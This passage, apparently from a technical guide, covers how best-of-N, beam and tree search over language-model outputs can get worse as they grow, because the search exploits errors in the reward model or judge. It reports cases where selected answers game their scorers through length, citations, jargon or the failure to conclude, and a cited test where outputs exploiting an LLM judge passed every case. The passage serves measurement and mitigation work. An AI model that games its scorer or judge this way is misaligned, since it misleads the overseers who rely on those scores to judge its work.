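If the falls are real, independent noise cannot be the cause, and the confidence score must favor bad steps. Text can be highly predictable because it is vague, repetitive or a common misconception, and the empty translations in the previous section showed how poorly a model's own probabilities can track quality. In 25 biology cases from the paper where a single sample was right and the beam of 4 was wrong, the wrong answer had the higher confidence score. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it,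 because a search that maximises confidence raises it on right answers too. A more informative comparison would include the questions on which the beam corrected a mistake.

The model's own probabilities worked well as a scorer for matrix multiplication, where a beam of 8 beat a beam of 2 by 16 points. In arithmetic, the most predictable next digit is often the right one. The matrix multiplication search also used a reward model to make the final choice, whereas the confidence-guided search used confidence throughout. Whether a score favors bad steps evidently depends on the task as well as the scorer.

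### Searches that return worse answers

*From Correctness to Utility* (Zhou, Cao and Ye, 2026) reports much larger falls. The paper compares four scorers built on the same 4-billion-parameter model but trained to predict different things. One predicts whether the steps are correct, one estimates the value of a partial solution, and one links partial solutions to final outcomes. The fourth, which the paper introduces, predicts how much a partial solution improves the success rate of small models that continue from it. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems for beam search with Llama-3.1-8B and N candidates at each stage.

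| What the scorer predicts | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of steps | 43.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| Value of the partial solution | 42.8% | 45.0% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Link to the final outcome | 50.2% | 53.2% | 57.8% | 65.6% |
| Improvement in success rate | 57.4% | 60.0% | 68.0% | 73.6% |

Between N = 8 and N = 100, the search guided by step correctness lost 105 of the 500 problems, far more than chance could explain. This is a reversal in the accuracy of the answer the user receives, unlike the losses in coverage. It recurred with a different base model, Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy on questions from China's university entrance examination fell from 61.6% at N = 20 to 42.3% at N = 100. With the other three scorers, a larger search usually helped, and with the fourth it never lowered accuracy.

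The likely reason is that the step-correctness scorer gave higher ratings to long solutions. Restating the problem, rechecking a finished calculation and describing what comes next all add correct steps but little progress. In one example, finding the tangent to a curve, the winning solution ran to 1,122 tokens without stating a final answer. In another, a simple dot product, it reached the right answer and then started again from the first step. Zhou and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, but when they trained a model to maximise this scorer's ratings, its answers also grew longer while its accuracy dropped.

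The search stopped after 24 rounds of expansion or 4,096 tokens, so a solution that never concludes counts as wrong. A search with four candidates may not produce such a solution, but one with a hundred at every stage probably produces several, and their correct steps keep their scores high enough to displace solutions that are nearly finished. This is the same kind of error as the empty translation, except that the scoring favors length instead of brevity.

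A mismatch between the scorer and the base model can cause similar problems. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) notes that a process reward model trained on one model's solutions often scores another model's solutions inaccurately, because they differ from its training data. The paper concludes that the best search method depends on the scorer as well as on the base model and the problem. Most published comparisons use a ready-made scorer, so a drop in performance in one of them may be weak evidence about a search whose scorer was trained on the base model's own solutions.

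### Curing a fall without changing the scorer

A search can also get worse because of how it divides its simulations among the options. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of MCTS modelled on AlphaZero, the chess and Go program. The base model was a fine-tuned Llama2-7B, and the scorer was a value network trained on whether that model's solutions reached the right answer. The tasks were GSM8K and Game24, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24.

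AlphaZero's rule for choosing where to search next resembles UCT but gives a larger exploration bonus to steps with higher probability under the base model. After the last simulation, the system chooses a step based on how many times the search visited each one.

The proposed replacement chooses the system's next step using Sequential Halving, which divides the simulations into equal rounds and drops the worse half of the options after each round. With 8 options and 24 simulations, there are three rounds of 8 simulations. Each of the 8 options gets one simulation in the first round, each of the remaining 4 gets two in the second, and each of the last 2 gets four in the third. This prevents the search from using all its simulations on an option that looks best at first. The method also adds random noise to the base model's preferences at the start, so it does not always consider the same options.

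| Budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero rule | GSM8K, Sequential Halving | Game24, AlphaZero rule | Game24, Sequential Halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

The large budget on GSM8K was 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per problem, more than twice the medium one. Each figure is an average over several search settings, and the standard deviation across settings was about one point at the medium and large budgets. Given that spread, the 3.1-point drop on GSM8K is clear, but the 1.4-point drop on Game24 is not. At its largest budget, the AlphaZero rule did no better on GSM8K than best-of-32, which scored 53.4% with about a fifth of the tokens.

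The new method adds Sequential Halving and also changes how the search chooses steps deeper in the tree, so Ugadiarov and colleagues removed the parts one at a time. With 50 simulations, the full method scored 60.1% on GSM8K. Removing Sequential Halving lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the random noise lowered it by 1.7.

The search trees behind wrong answers showed that the AlphaZero rule had spent most of its visits on a few steps and neglected possibly better ones. Larger budgets made this imbalance worse. In games, by contrast, MCTS became pathological when a large exploration constant spread the visits too evenly. The two failures call for opposite adjustments, so increasing exploration is not a general fix.

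The value network was the same throughout, so its errors did not make the fall in accuracy inevitable. They may still have contributed, because visits can easily concentrate on an overrated step. A noisy scorer can therefore support a larger search under one allocation rule but not under another, so a fall in accuracy is not enough to conclude that the scorer has reached its limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) applies a related idea to beam search, dividing new continuations among the kept paths according to how uncertain their scores are.

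### Newer models and agents

Wider search still helps in some recent experiments. In *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026), widening the beam from 1 to 3 raised accuracy on a set of logic puzzles from 34% to 46%, but a test that stops at 3 would miss most turning points. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested wider search with Qwen3-1.7B as the base model, keeping 4 paths and sampling up to 12 continuations of each. The paper's own scorer had its clearest advantage at the larger settings. A scorer trained on automatically guessed step labels did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations.

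Few results exist for current reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. The experiments in this section mostly used base models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, several of them from 2023 or 2024. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used reasoning models as scorers, which write out a check of each step before rating it. A scorer with 1.5 billion parameters guided beam search on MATH problems better than a conventional scorer built on the same model, although it was trained on about 8,000 step labels and the conventional one on about 712,000. The solutions were generated by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model.

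The drops in output quality measured on small models may not carry over to a base model that reasons at length. Such a model often goes back and corrects its own mistakes, so a wrong step matters less. A scorer that prunes at a wrong step may therefore discard a solution the model was about to correct. Long reasoning also gives the scorer many more steps to misjudge. No experiment described here separates these effects.

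There is even less evidence on agents, which act in an environment instead of writing an answer. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues report that tree search works best where a program can reliably check the final result, as in mathematics and coding. Agents usually receive a mixture of feedback and, according to the survey, typically use 20 to 50 simulations.

*Look Ahead* (2026) varied the search settings separately for an embodied agent, which controls a body in a physical or simulated world. The agent never completed its task without search. Beam search that looked four steps ahead, with eight candidate actions and four kept paths, succeeded 18% of the time. Keeping eight paths lowered this to 10% and increased the running time from 47 to 87 seconds. With smaller settings, looking two, four or eight steps ahead made no difference to success. If each setting had 50 trials, the fall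 from 18% to 10% would mean only four fewer successes, so it is weak evidence of a point beyond which more search hurts. The average reward also fell, from 103.2 to 92.2, so the extra paths brought no visible benefit.

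## How to tell that a search has gone too far

A rising score from the reward model is no evidence of better answers, so someone has to judge a sample of answers independently of the reward model to tell whether a search has gone too far. A good test uses problems like those the system will face and tests every search budget on the same problems.

### Find a better judge than the scorer

A useful check does not share the scorer's mistakes. For arithmetic, this can be the known answer, and for a program, a set of tests that the scorer has never used. For an essay or a piece of advice, it is usually an expert who has not seen the scores. But a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning, tests that cover too little can pass a faulty program, and an expert can overlook a mistake in fluent prose.

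When human ratings are too expensive, another model can judge the outputs. *WebGPT* (2021) used a second reward model, trained on separate data, to rate the answers that the first one selected. Its ratings predicted human preferences well up to best-of-64. The paper predicts that larger searches would eventually exploit the second model's errors too, making its ratings too high. People should therefore check some of the judging model's ratings, especially for answers selected from the largest pools.

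Language models used as judges can fail badly when outputs exploit their weaknesses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a test by Wahi on 47 contract-analysis cases, in which the pass rate was 100% for outputs that exploited the judge and 68.1% for a clean baseline.

### Use one pool for every budget

The obvious way to measure best-of-64 is to run it many times, but each run needs 64 new answers and reveals nothing about best-of-32. *WebGPT* gives a more efficient method. Draw M answers to a problem, score them all, and sort them from the lowest score to the highest. To estimate best-of-n for any n up to M, give the answer ranked i from the bottom the weight

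C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The weighted sum of the answers' true qualities is the estimate.

The formula counts the possible searches. There are C(M, n) ways to pick n answers from the pool, and answer i wins whenever the other n − 1 come from the i − 1 answers below it. The estimate averages over all these searches, so it is unbiased. Here are the weights for the four candidate answers to the problem of Beth's cookies:

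| Rank from the bottom | Answer | Correct? | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | No | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | Yes | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | Yes | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | No | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Estimated accuracy** | | | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

If several answers have the same score, their order is arbitrary, so each should be counted at the average quality of the tied group. Ties can be common. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested a GPT-5 judge on 5,000 prompts. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs it rated.

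The estimate becomes noisier as n approaches the pool size M, because best-of-M depends on a single answer per problem. The pool should therefore be several times larger than the largest budget being tested. An expert doesn't need to label the whole pool, because most of the weight falls on the highest-ranked answers. With 256 answers, the top ten carry about 95% of the weight for best-of-64, so the expert could label those ten and a few random others for comparison.

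The formula applies only when the answers are drawn independently and the one with the highest score is selected. To test majority voting or the weighted variant, one can apply the voting rule to many random subsets of the pool.

### Plot both curves

The next step is to average the proxy score and the true quality over all problems and plot both against n. A logarithmic scale suits n because going from 10 candidates to 20 matters far more than going from 1,000 to 1,010. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole problems, since answers to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Hariri and colleagues caution that such intervals treat the candidate pools as fixed. Measuring how much results would vary in a complete rerun also requires drawing new pools.

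Hariri and colleagues' data contain a clear reversal in a reasoning model. They drew 80 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 to each of 120 competition problems. Selecting the answer with the highest average log-probability per token reduced accuracy from 75.6% with one answer to 65.8% with 80. Selecting by the log-probability of the whole answer instead raised accuracy to 77.5%. The two scores differ only in whether they divide by length, so a sweep has to use the same scoring rule as the system will.

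The highest point on a measured curve is partly luck, so the fall after it looks larger than it is. This is selection bias again, now in the choice of n. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore accept a fall only if its interval, widened to account for every budget they compared, stays above zero. Another safeguard is to choose the peak on half of the problems and measure the fall on the other half.

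An average can also hide a decline on some problems. Plotting easy and hard problems separately can reveal it, as long as the groups are fixed before the sweep or based on answers not used in it. Otherwise, chance successes in the pool would affect which problems count as easy.

### Look closely at the top scores

The quality-given-score curve shows where a fall in quality comes from. It plots the true quality of answers at each score rank within a problem, averaged over all problems. Equal bins are too coarse at the top, because at N = 64 about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. Bins that halve in width each time (the top half, the top quarter, the top eighth and so on) work better.

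Gui and colleagues prove that a best-of-n curve estimated from a pool of outputs cannot change direction more often than average quality does as reward-model rank increases. If the estimated curve dips but average quality rises steadily with rank, the calculation must contain a mistake.

They also examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers that the reward model ranked in the top eighth were at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of programming tasks. In one, results with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at N = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. In three others, results got worse from the second candidate onwards, by up to 17 points. Someone looking only for a peak partway along the curve would miss these three, so every sweep should include N = 1.

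The quality of the top eighth predicted where a smaller budget would help on held-out prompts with an AUROC of 0.983. But ordinary ranking accuracy within prompts did almost as well, at 0.972, and only nine of 130 tests had a clear benefit to predict. The curve's main advantage is that it also shows which budgets are at risk.

In another of their experiments, the reward model Tulu-3 8B rated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When it saw both question and answer, the accuracy of its top-rated answers did not clearly fall as N, the number of answers it chose from, increased. When it saw only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and dropped 6 points by N = 256. There was no clear fall when the question was hidden but the usual chat format was kept, so the format may have mattered more than the missing question. To avoid misrepresenting a scorer, a test should give it the same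 input it gets in use, including the formatting.

### Separate missing answers from rejected ones

When a search returns a wrong answer, either it found no correct candidate (a generation failure) or it found one but did not select it (a selection failure). For best-of-n, the generation failure rate is one minus coverage, and the selection failure rate is coverage minus accuracy. In Hariri and colleagues' example, 10 of the 120 problems had no correct answer among the 80 sampled, so more sampling could help with those. In another 31, the search had a correct answer but returned a wrong one, and more sampling would not help.

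Coverage can mislead when the right answer is easy to guess. On a question with four options, 80 random guesses almost always include the right one, so nearly every error would look like a selection failure.

Landesberg's "recovery" measures how much of the possible gain a scorer achieves:

(quality of the selected answer − quality of a random answer) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random answer).

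Recovery is 100% for perfect selection and 0% for random choice. The GPT-5 judge recovered 21% when choosing among four answers, although its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference ratings. Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts, and within prompts it was only 0.27. In Hariri and colleagues' example, recovery at 80 answers is −60%, so picking at random would have been much better.

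### Vary one setting at a time in a tree search

The pool method does not work for tree search, because the candidates share beginnings and the search drops some before they are finished. Each setting therefore needs its own runs, preferably with several random seeds. Width, depth and the number of simulations should vary one at a time, as should the number of candidates and the number of paths kept in beam search. Recording tokens and calls to the scorer shows how each change affects the amount of computation.

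Dalal and colleagues suggest a small pilot that compares beam widths of 1 and 2. If the wider beam does not help, they consider the scorer too noisy for a wider search. But a small pilot can easily miss a real gain. If the two widths give different results on a fifth of 200 problems, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points. A gain at width 2 also does not guarantee a gain at larger widths, just as an early gain in best-of-N does not rule out a decline at larger N.

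One can measure the scorer's accuracy at each depth by taking pairs of partial answers that the search compared and having the base model finish each one many times. The share of correct endings estimates a partial answer's quality, and the scorer should give the higher score to the one with the larger share. With 16 endings, the standard error can be as large as 12.5 percentage points, so pairs of similar quality need many more endings. If the scorer is accurate on finished answers but not on early steps, pruning is the likely cause when deeper search makes outputs worse. Saving the discarded paths lets one check whether any of them could still have succeeded, as Yu and colleagues did.

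### How many answers does a test need?

If an error affects 1% of answers, the probability that it doesn't appear in a sample of m answers is 0.99^m. This drops below 5% at m = 299, so a sample of about 300 answers gives a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. For an error rate r, the required sample size is roughly 3/r.

A pilot run can therefore miss an error that often determines the result of a larger search. In the cookie example where only 0.1% of answers fool the scorer, a sample of 300 contains none of them 74% of the time, but best-of-1,000 returns the right answer only 37% of the time.

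The same arithmetic can be used to choose the size of a test. The probability that an error with rate r appears among N draws is at most N·r. To keep the possible loss below 5 percentage points at N = 100, r must be below about 0.05%, and establishing that takes about 6,000 answers without such an error. Those answers should come from many different problems, because the error rate can vary between problems. If the rate is 1% on every problem, the error appears among 100 draws 63% of the time. If it is 10% on a tenth of the problems and zero on the rest, the average is still 1%, but the error appears among 100 draws only about 10% of the time.

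Even a large test leaves the results of bigger searches uncertain. Gui and colleagues prove that for any measured quality curve, there is another that is almost identical up to the size of the pool but later falls back to the quality of a random answer.

### Measuring the amount of search

Instead of N, researchers often plot quality against the KL divergence between the selected answers and the base model's. The usual estimate for best-of-N is

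ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The winner's rank x has density N·x^(N−1), whereas the rank of a single draw is uniform, so the divergence is the average of ln(N·x^(N−1)) over winners. The average of ln x over winners is −1/N, so the divergence equals ln N − (N−1)/N. This is 1.4 nats at N = 10, 3.6 at N = 100 and 5.9 at N = 1,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for KL divergence from the original model, ln N − (N − 1)/N, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model gives one of two answers with equal probability and the scorer prefers the first. However many answers the search draws, it can at most make the first answer certain, which is a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. At N = 100 the formula gives 3.6. The formula overstates the change because drawing the same answer again adds no new option.

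The formula is nearly exact when repeats are unlikely. If no answer has a probability above δ, the overestimate is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With δ at one in a million and N = 100, this bound is about 0.02. Long texts usually meet this condition, but multiple-choice letters and short numbers do not.

For those cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses the winner's probability p under the base model. If s = 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that this answer appears at least once among the N draws, the estimate is

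(1 − s)·(ln N + (N − 1)·ln(1 − p) − (N − 1)/N) + s·ln(s/p),

averaged over several searches. It gives the usual formula when p is tiny and ln 2 in the two-answer example when N is large.

The KL divergence of best-of-N depends only on N, so it can't show by itself that a search has gone too far. It is also a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that training a model against a scorer used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar effect. The cookie example shows the same problem. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a divergence of −ln s for drawing until an answer falls in an accepted set, where s is now the share of answers in that set. A checker that accepts the 30% of answers that are right and the 1% that are misleading has a divergence of 1.17 nats, about the same as the 1.20 for best-of-8. Yet the checker leads to the right answer 97% of the time, and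 best-of-8 only 87%.

### Warning signs that need no labels

Some signs that a search has gone too far can be monitored without labels, which are expensive. The evidence for these signs is weaker, and none of them can replace a labelled sweep.

**Small score margins.** If the top two scores are almost equal, the choice between them may be close to random. Dalal and colleagues recorded 2,770 beam selections on biology questions, using the model's own confidence as the score. The top two scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44.3% of them. But they report no such figure for their better scorer, so it is unclear whether margins distinguish good scorers from bad ones. A margin can also be small because both candidates are equally good, and a wrong answer can win by a large margin. In four of the biology errors mentioned earlier, the beam's wrong answer scored between 1.2 and 3.9 points higher than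 the right one.

The overall spread of the top scores is no better a guide. Gui and colleagues used it to predict where a smaller budget would help and got an AUROC of 0.355, with an interval that includes the 0.5 expected by chance. The spread does not show whether the highest-scoring answers are right or wrong.

**Disagreement between scorers.** A second scorer can rate the outputs that the first scorer selects at each n. If the second scorer's ratings level off or fall while the first's keep rising, the search may be exploiting the first scorer's errors. Agreement is much less informative. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that, on graded criteria, language-model judges and classifier-like models that return only a verdict and a probability agreed more with each other than with human ratings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that combining scorers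 reduces the exploitation of scoring errors but does not eliminate it.

**Repeated features among the winners.** If winners become longer, or increasingly share a layout or a stock phrase, the scorer may be rewarding that feature. The pool method can measure this without labels by tracking a feature such as answer length instead of quality. The clearest evidence comes from training rather than search. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions lost 43 percentage points of accuracy while its answers gained citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that answers that exploited a reward model had similar internal activations in the model, which differed from those of normal answers. Good answers can also be longer, so these trends are mainly useful for deciding which winners to check.

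### An invented sweep

Suppose a team plans to use best-of-8 on mathematics questions. It draws eight answers to each of 1,000 questions, which an earlier test divided into 800 easy and 200 hard ones, and checks every final answer. Here is the share of correct answers at each score rank, with the average proxy score for the hard questions:

| Rank from the bottom | Easy, correct | Hard, correct | Hard, proxy score |
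|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 70% | 15% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 84% | 25% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 88% | 30% | 0.52 |
| 6 | 92% | 35% | 0.60 |
| 7 | 95% | 30% | 0.70 |
| 8 | 99% | 15% | 0.85 |

For best-of-2, the weights from the lowest rank to the highest are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7, each divided by 28. For best-of-4, the three lowest ranks have zero weight and the other five have weights of 1, 4, 10, 20 and 35, each divided by 70. Computing coverage requires the answers to each question. Here, 120 of the hard questions have three correct answers each, and the other 80 have none.

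| n | All questions, accuracy | Easy, accuracy | Hard, accuracy | Hard, coverage | Hard, proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 78.1% | 91.3% | 25.4% | 38.6% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 81.4% | 96.0% | 23.1% | 55.7% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 82.2% | 99.0% | 15.0% | 60.0% | 0.85 |

Overall accuracy rises up to n = 8, so the average alone would support the team's plan. On the hard questions, however, accuracy falls by 10.4 points between n = 2 and n = 8, ending lower than with a single answer. Resampling the hard questions gives an interval of roughly 6 to 15 points for this fall. Accounting for the fact that n = 2 was chosen because accuracy peaked there would widen the interval slightly, but not enough to include zero.

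The fall comes from selecting wrong answers, since coverage keeps rising. At n = 8, the search finds a correct answer but selects a wrong one on 90 of the 200 hard questions. This happens because the top-scoring answer on hard questions is right only half as often as the one ranked just below it, as the first table shows. On these questions, n = 2 is the best budget tested, and the search has gone too far by n = 8. On easy questions, n = 8 is the best budget tested, but the sweep doesn't show whether n = 16 would be better or worse.

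## What to change when more search hurts

The team in the invented sweep could raise overall accuracy from 82.2% to 84.3% by generating two answers instead of eight for each hard question. Easy questions would still get eight, and the average would fall to 6.8. This works only if the team can tell hard questions from easy ones before it searches. If it can't, or if answers are poor even with the best number per question, it has to change how much the choice depends on the top score, how the search combines scores, or the scorer itself.

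### Stop at a measured N

HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, chooses N from a set of answers that have both proxy scores and true scores. It replaces each proxy score with its rank x among the base model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and uses the true quality q(x) at each rank to solve

∫ q(x)·(1 + N ln x)·x^(N−1) dx = 0.

The left-hand side is the slope of average quality as N increases, so quality stops rising or falling at the solution. In the cookie example where 1% of answers fool the scorer, accuracy peaks at the solution, N = 10.0.

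HedgeTune needs true scores only once, for calibration, and they can come from people or from a stronger judge that takes too much compute to run in every search. HedgeTune adds little to a labelled sweep for best-of-N, because the pool method in the previous section uses the same labels to estimate quality at every N. The equation can also have several solutions, as in the earlier layout example, so each one needs comparing with its neighbours, with N = 1 and with the largest N the compute budget allows. HedgeTune is more useful for tuning the methods below, which have a continuous setting.

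Stopping early saves computation, but accuracy cannot rise above the peak, which is 88% in the cookie example. A new scorer, a new base model or a different kind of question also requires new labels.

### Rely less on the top score

Soft best-of-N, which the robot-control study used for soft selection, chooses each of N candidates with probability proportional to e^(λ·score), so a larger λ gives the scores more weight. For the four cookie answers with scores of 0.91, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.40, the chance of returning a correct answer is 50% at λ = 0, 61% at λ = 5 and 12% at λ = 100.

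Raising λ helps as long as score and quality are positively correlated among the candidates when each candidate is weighted by its current chance of selection. HedgeTune looks for the λ at which this correlation reaches zero.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a proxy score that was wrong only for the top 5% of answers. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with the best λ had a true score about 10% higher than best-of-N. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which also supplied the true scores. When raising N began to lower the true score under best-of-N, soft best-of-N with a suitable λ kept the score at its peak. When the proxy score was misleading throughout, the best λ was zero, so search gave no benefit.

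Best-of-Poisson generates one candidate plus a random number of others, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring one. Khalaf and colleagues show that it nearly achieves the best possible trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence from the base model. For the same average proxy score, its divergence is at most 0.007 above the minimum.

That result concerns the proxy score, so it offers no protection against scoring errors. In the cookie example, Best-of-Poisson is right with probability

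0.99·e^(−0.01μ) − 0.69·e^(−0.31μ).

This method peaks at 86%, slightly below the 88% of best-of-10, when it uses about 11 candidates on average. Its random budget is sometimes too small and sometimes too large. Its practical advantage is that μ can vary continuously, whereas N must be a whole number.

### A floor under quality

InferenceTimePessimism, which Huang and colleagues proposed as an alternative to best-of-N, has one setting for the amount of computation and another for how far to trust the scores. It first draws N candidates and gives each the weight

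max(0, (score − t)/β),

where β is a setting chosen in advance and the algorithm picks t so that the weights average 1. For the four cookie answers and β = 0.1, t is 0.773 and the weights are 1.37, 1.57, 1.07 and 0. The algorithm then goes through a fresh set of candidates and accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight any score could have. It returns the first candidate it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the base model, although for their main GSM8K plot Huang and colleagues used best-of-N as the fallback.

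If the same four cookie answers came up repeatedly, the search would pick the overrated wrong one 39% of the time instead of always. Above t, the weight rises linearly with the score, whereas in soft best-of-N it rises exponentially. An answer's probability can therefore exceed its base-model probability by only a limited factor, however many candidates the search draws.

Theorem 4.1 of the paper turns this limit into a guarantee. Once N is large enough, the average shortfall from the target is at most a constant times

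√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β,

where C is the coverage coefficient and ε the scorer's root-mean-square error. N does not appear in the bound, so quality cannot fall below this floor as the search grows. It may still fall towards the floor if it starts above it. The best β is of order ε/√C. For C = 10, ε = 0.01 and constants of 1, the bound is 0.09, compared with 0.33 for best-of-N at its best N. The required number of candidates is about 316 times a logarithmic factor, so this protection can cost more computation than best-of-N.

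The floor is useful only if β suits the scorer. Suppose again that 30% of the cookie answers are right, 1% are misleading and score 1.0, and 69% are plainly wrong and score 0.1. The table shows accuracy for very large N, first when right answers score 0.9 and then when they score 0.5.

| Method | Right answers score 0.9 | Right answers score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0% | 0% |
| Soft best-of-N, best λ | 93% | 59% |
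| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.2 | 96% | 71% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.12 | 96% | 93% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.001 | 0% | 0% |

InferenceTimePessimism does better than best-of-10 in both cases when β is well chosen. But at β = 0.001, small differences in score affect the weights so strongly that only misleading answers have any weight, and the theorem's lower bound is too low to rule this out.

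Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-8,192, using Phi-3-Mini as the base model. The table shows each method's change in accuracy from a single answer, as a percentage of the base model's accuracy, with best-of-N listed first.

| Scorer | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics and chemistry | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 → +0.9 | −5.6 → −0.7 | +3.3 → +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 → +5.6 | +7.6 → +14.3 | +15.4 → +18.4 |
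| Llama-RM | +12.1 → +12.0 | +25.4 → +24.5 | +41.7 → +41.5 |
| ArmoRM | +13.1 → +12.4 | +16.2 → +21.1 | +21.7 → +26.7 |

The clearest benefit is on GSM8K with OASST, where best-of-N had made the answers worse. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favors the new method, because the new method gets the best β for each case while best-of-N keeps N at 8,192. Tuning N might remove much of the difference, and the theory for right-or-wrong answers predicts that best-of-N does nearly as well at its best N.

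### Penalise unfamiliar candidates

The methods above treat all high scores alike, but a reward model may be less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base model. The network is less accurate on unfamiliar answers, so the method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of the network's error from the reward model's score. Training the network requires prompts but no correct answers. At inference time, the penalty requires about as much compute as another pass through the reward model.

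The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and OASST as the scorer, with up to 512 candidates. The network learned only from GSM8K answers. Each cell gives peak accuracy and accuracy at N = 512, in per cent.

| Problems | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
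| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The paper describes a steady improvement on GSM8K, but the averages fall by 1.5 points after the peak. They fell by 7.7 points without the penalty, so it removes most of the decline. On the two less familiar sets of problems, choosing the most familiar answer worked better than also using the reward model. A team that uses the penalty should therefore test it alone, because the reward model may be making the answers worse.

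On GSM8K, giving the penalty 60–80% of the total weight worked best. Network size also matters, because a network that reproduces unfamiliar answers too well cannot detect them. Larger networks reproduced the reward model's features with about half the error of smaller ones, but accuracy at N = 512 was 78–80%, compared with 81–82% for the smaller networks.

In the paper's examples, the penalty favors short answers in the required format, so some of the gain may come from choosing answers that the marking program can read. The penalty also discourages unusual but correct solutions and does little against common mistakes, because those are familiar.

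For Atari games, Hallak and colleagues had earlier developed a correction for tree search with a similar purpose. It reduces the value of every first action except the one the agent would choose without search, because the agent's value function is less reliable after actions it rarely took in training. With A possible actions and a search d steps deep, the reduction is γ^d times

√(ln A)·(δₑ√d − δₒ√(d−1)) − (δₑ − δₒ)/√8.

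Here γ is the discount per step, δₒ is the change in estimated value after one step of lookahead for the agent's own action, and δₑ is the average change for the other actions. With 18 actions, a depth of 4 and δₑ twice as large as δₒ, the expression equals 3.5 times δₒ. The search departs from the agent's habit only if an alternative looks better by more than that after discounting.

With the correction, median scores over 200 episodes rose with depth in every game tested. At depth 4, several were more than double the score without search, and the BeamRider score was about five times as high. The researchers multiplied the correction by a constant and tried several values, so this remedy also needs tuning. Too large a constant would make the search always copy the agent's original choice. The exhaustive search also takes a lot of computation, since 18 actions over four steps give almost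 105,000 sequences.

### Combine several judgements

An ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models and uses their average, or more cautiously their lowest score. If the errors of k scorers have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With a correlation of 0.5, four scorers reduce the standard deviation of the error by 21%, and no number of scorers can reduce it by more than 29%.

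When combining scorers, shared blind spots matter more than average noise. In the cookie example, best-of-100 is right 37% of the time because 1% of answers wrongly get high scores. If a second scorer gives half of those answers low scores and the search uses the lower of the two scores, accuracy rises to 61%. Adding a third scorer that catches half of the remaining misleading answers raises accuracy to 78%, but adding one with the same blind spots as the second leaves it at 61%. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023), which Huang and colleagues cite, concludes in its subtitle that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

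Adding a different kind of check, such as running a program, may help more than adding reward models trained on the same preferences. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, which suggests that shared errors are common. Each extra scorer also has to rate every candidate, although one that needs little compute could first discard the obviously bad answers.

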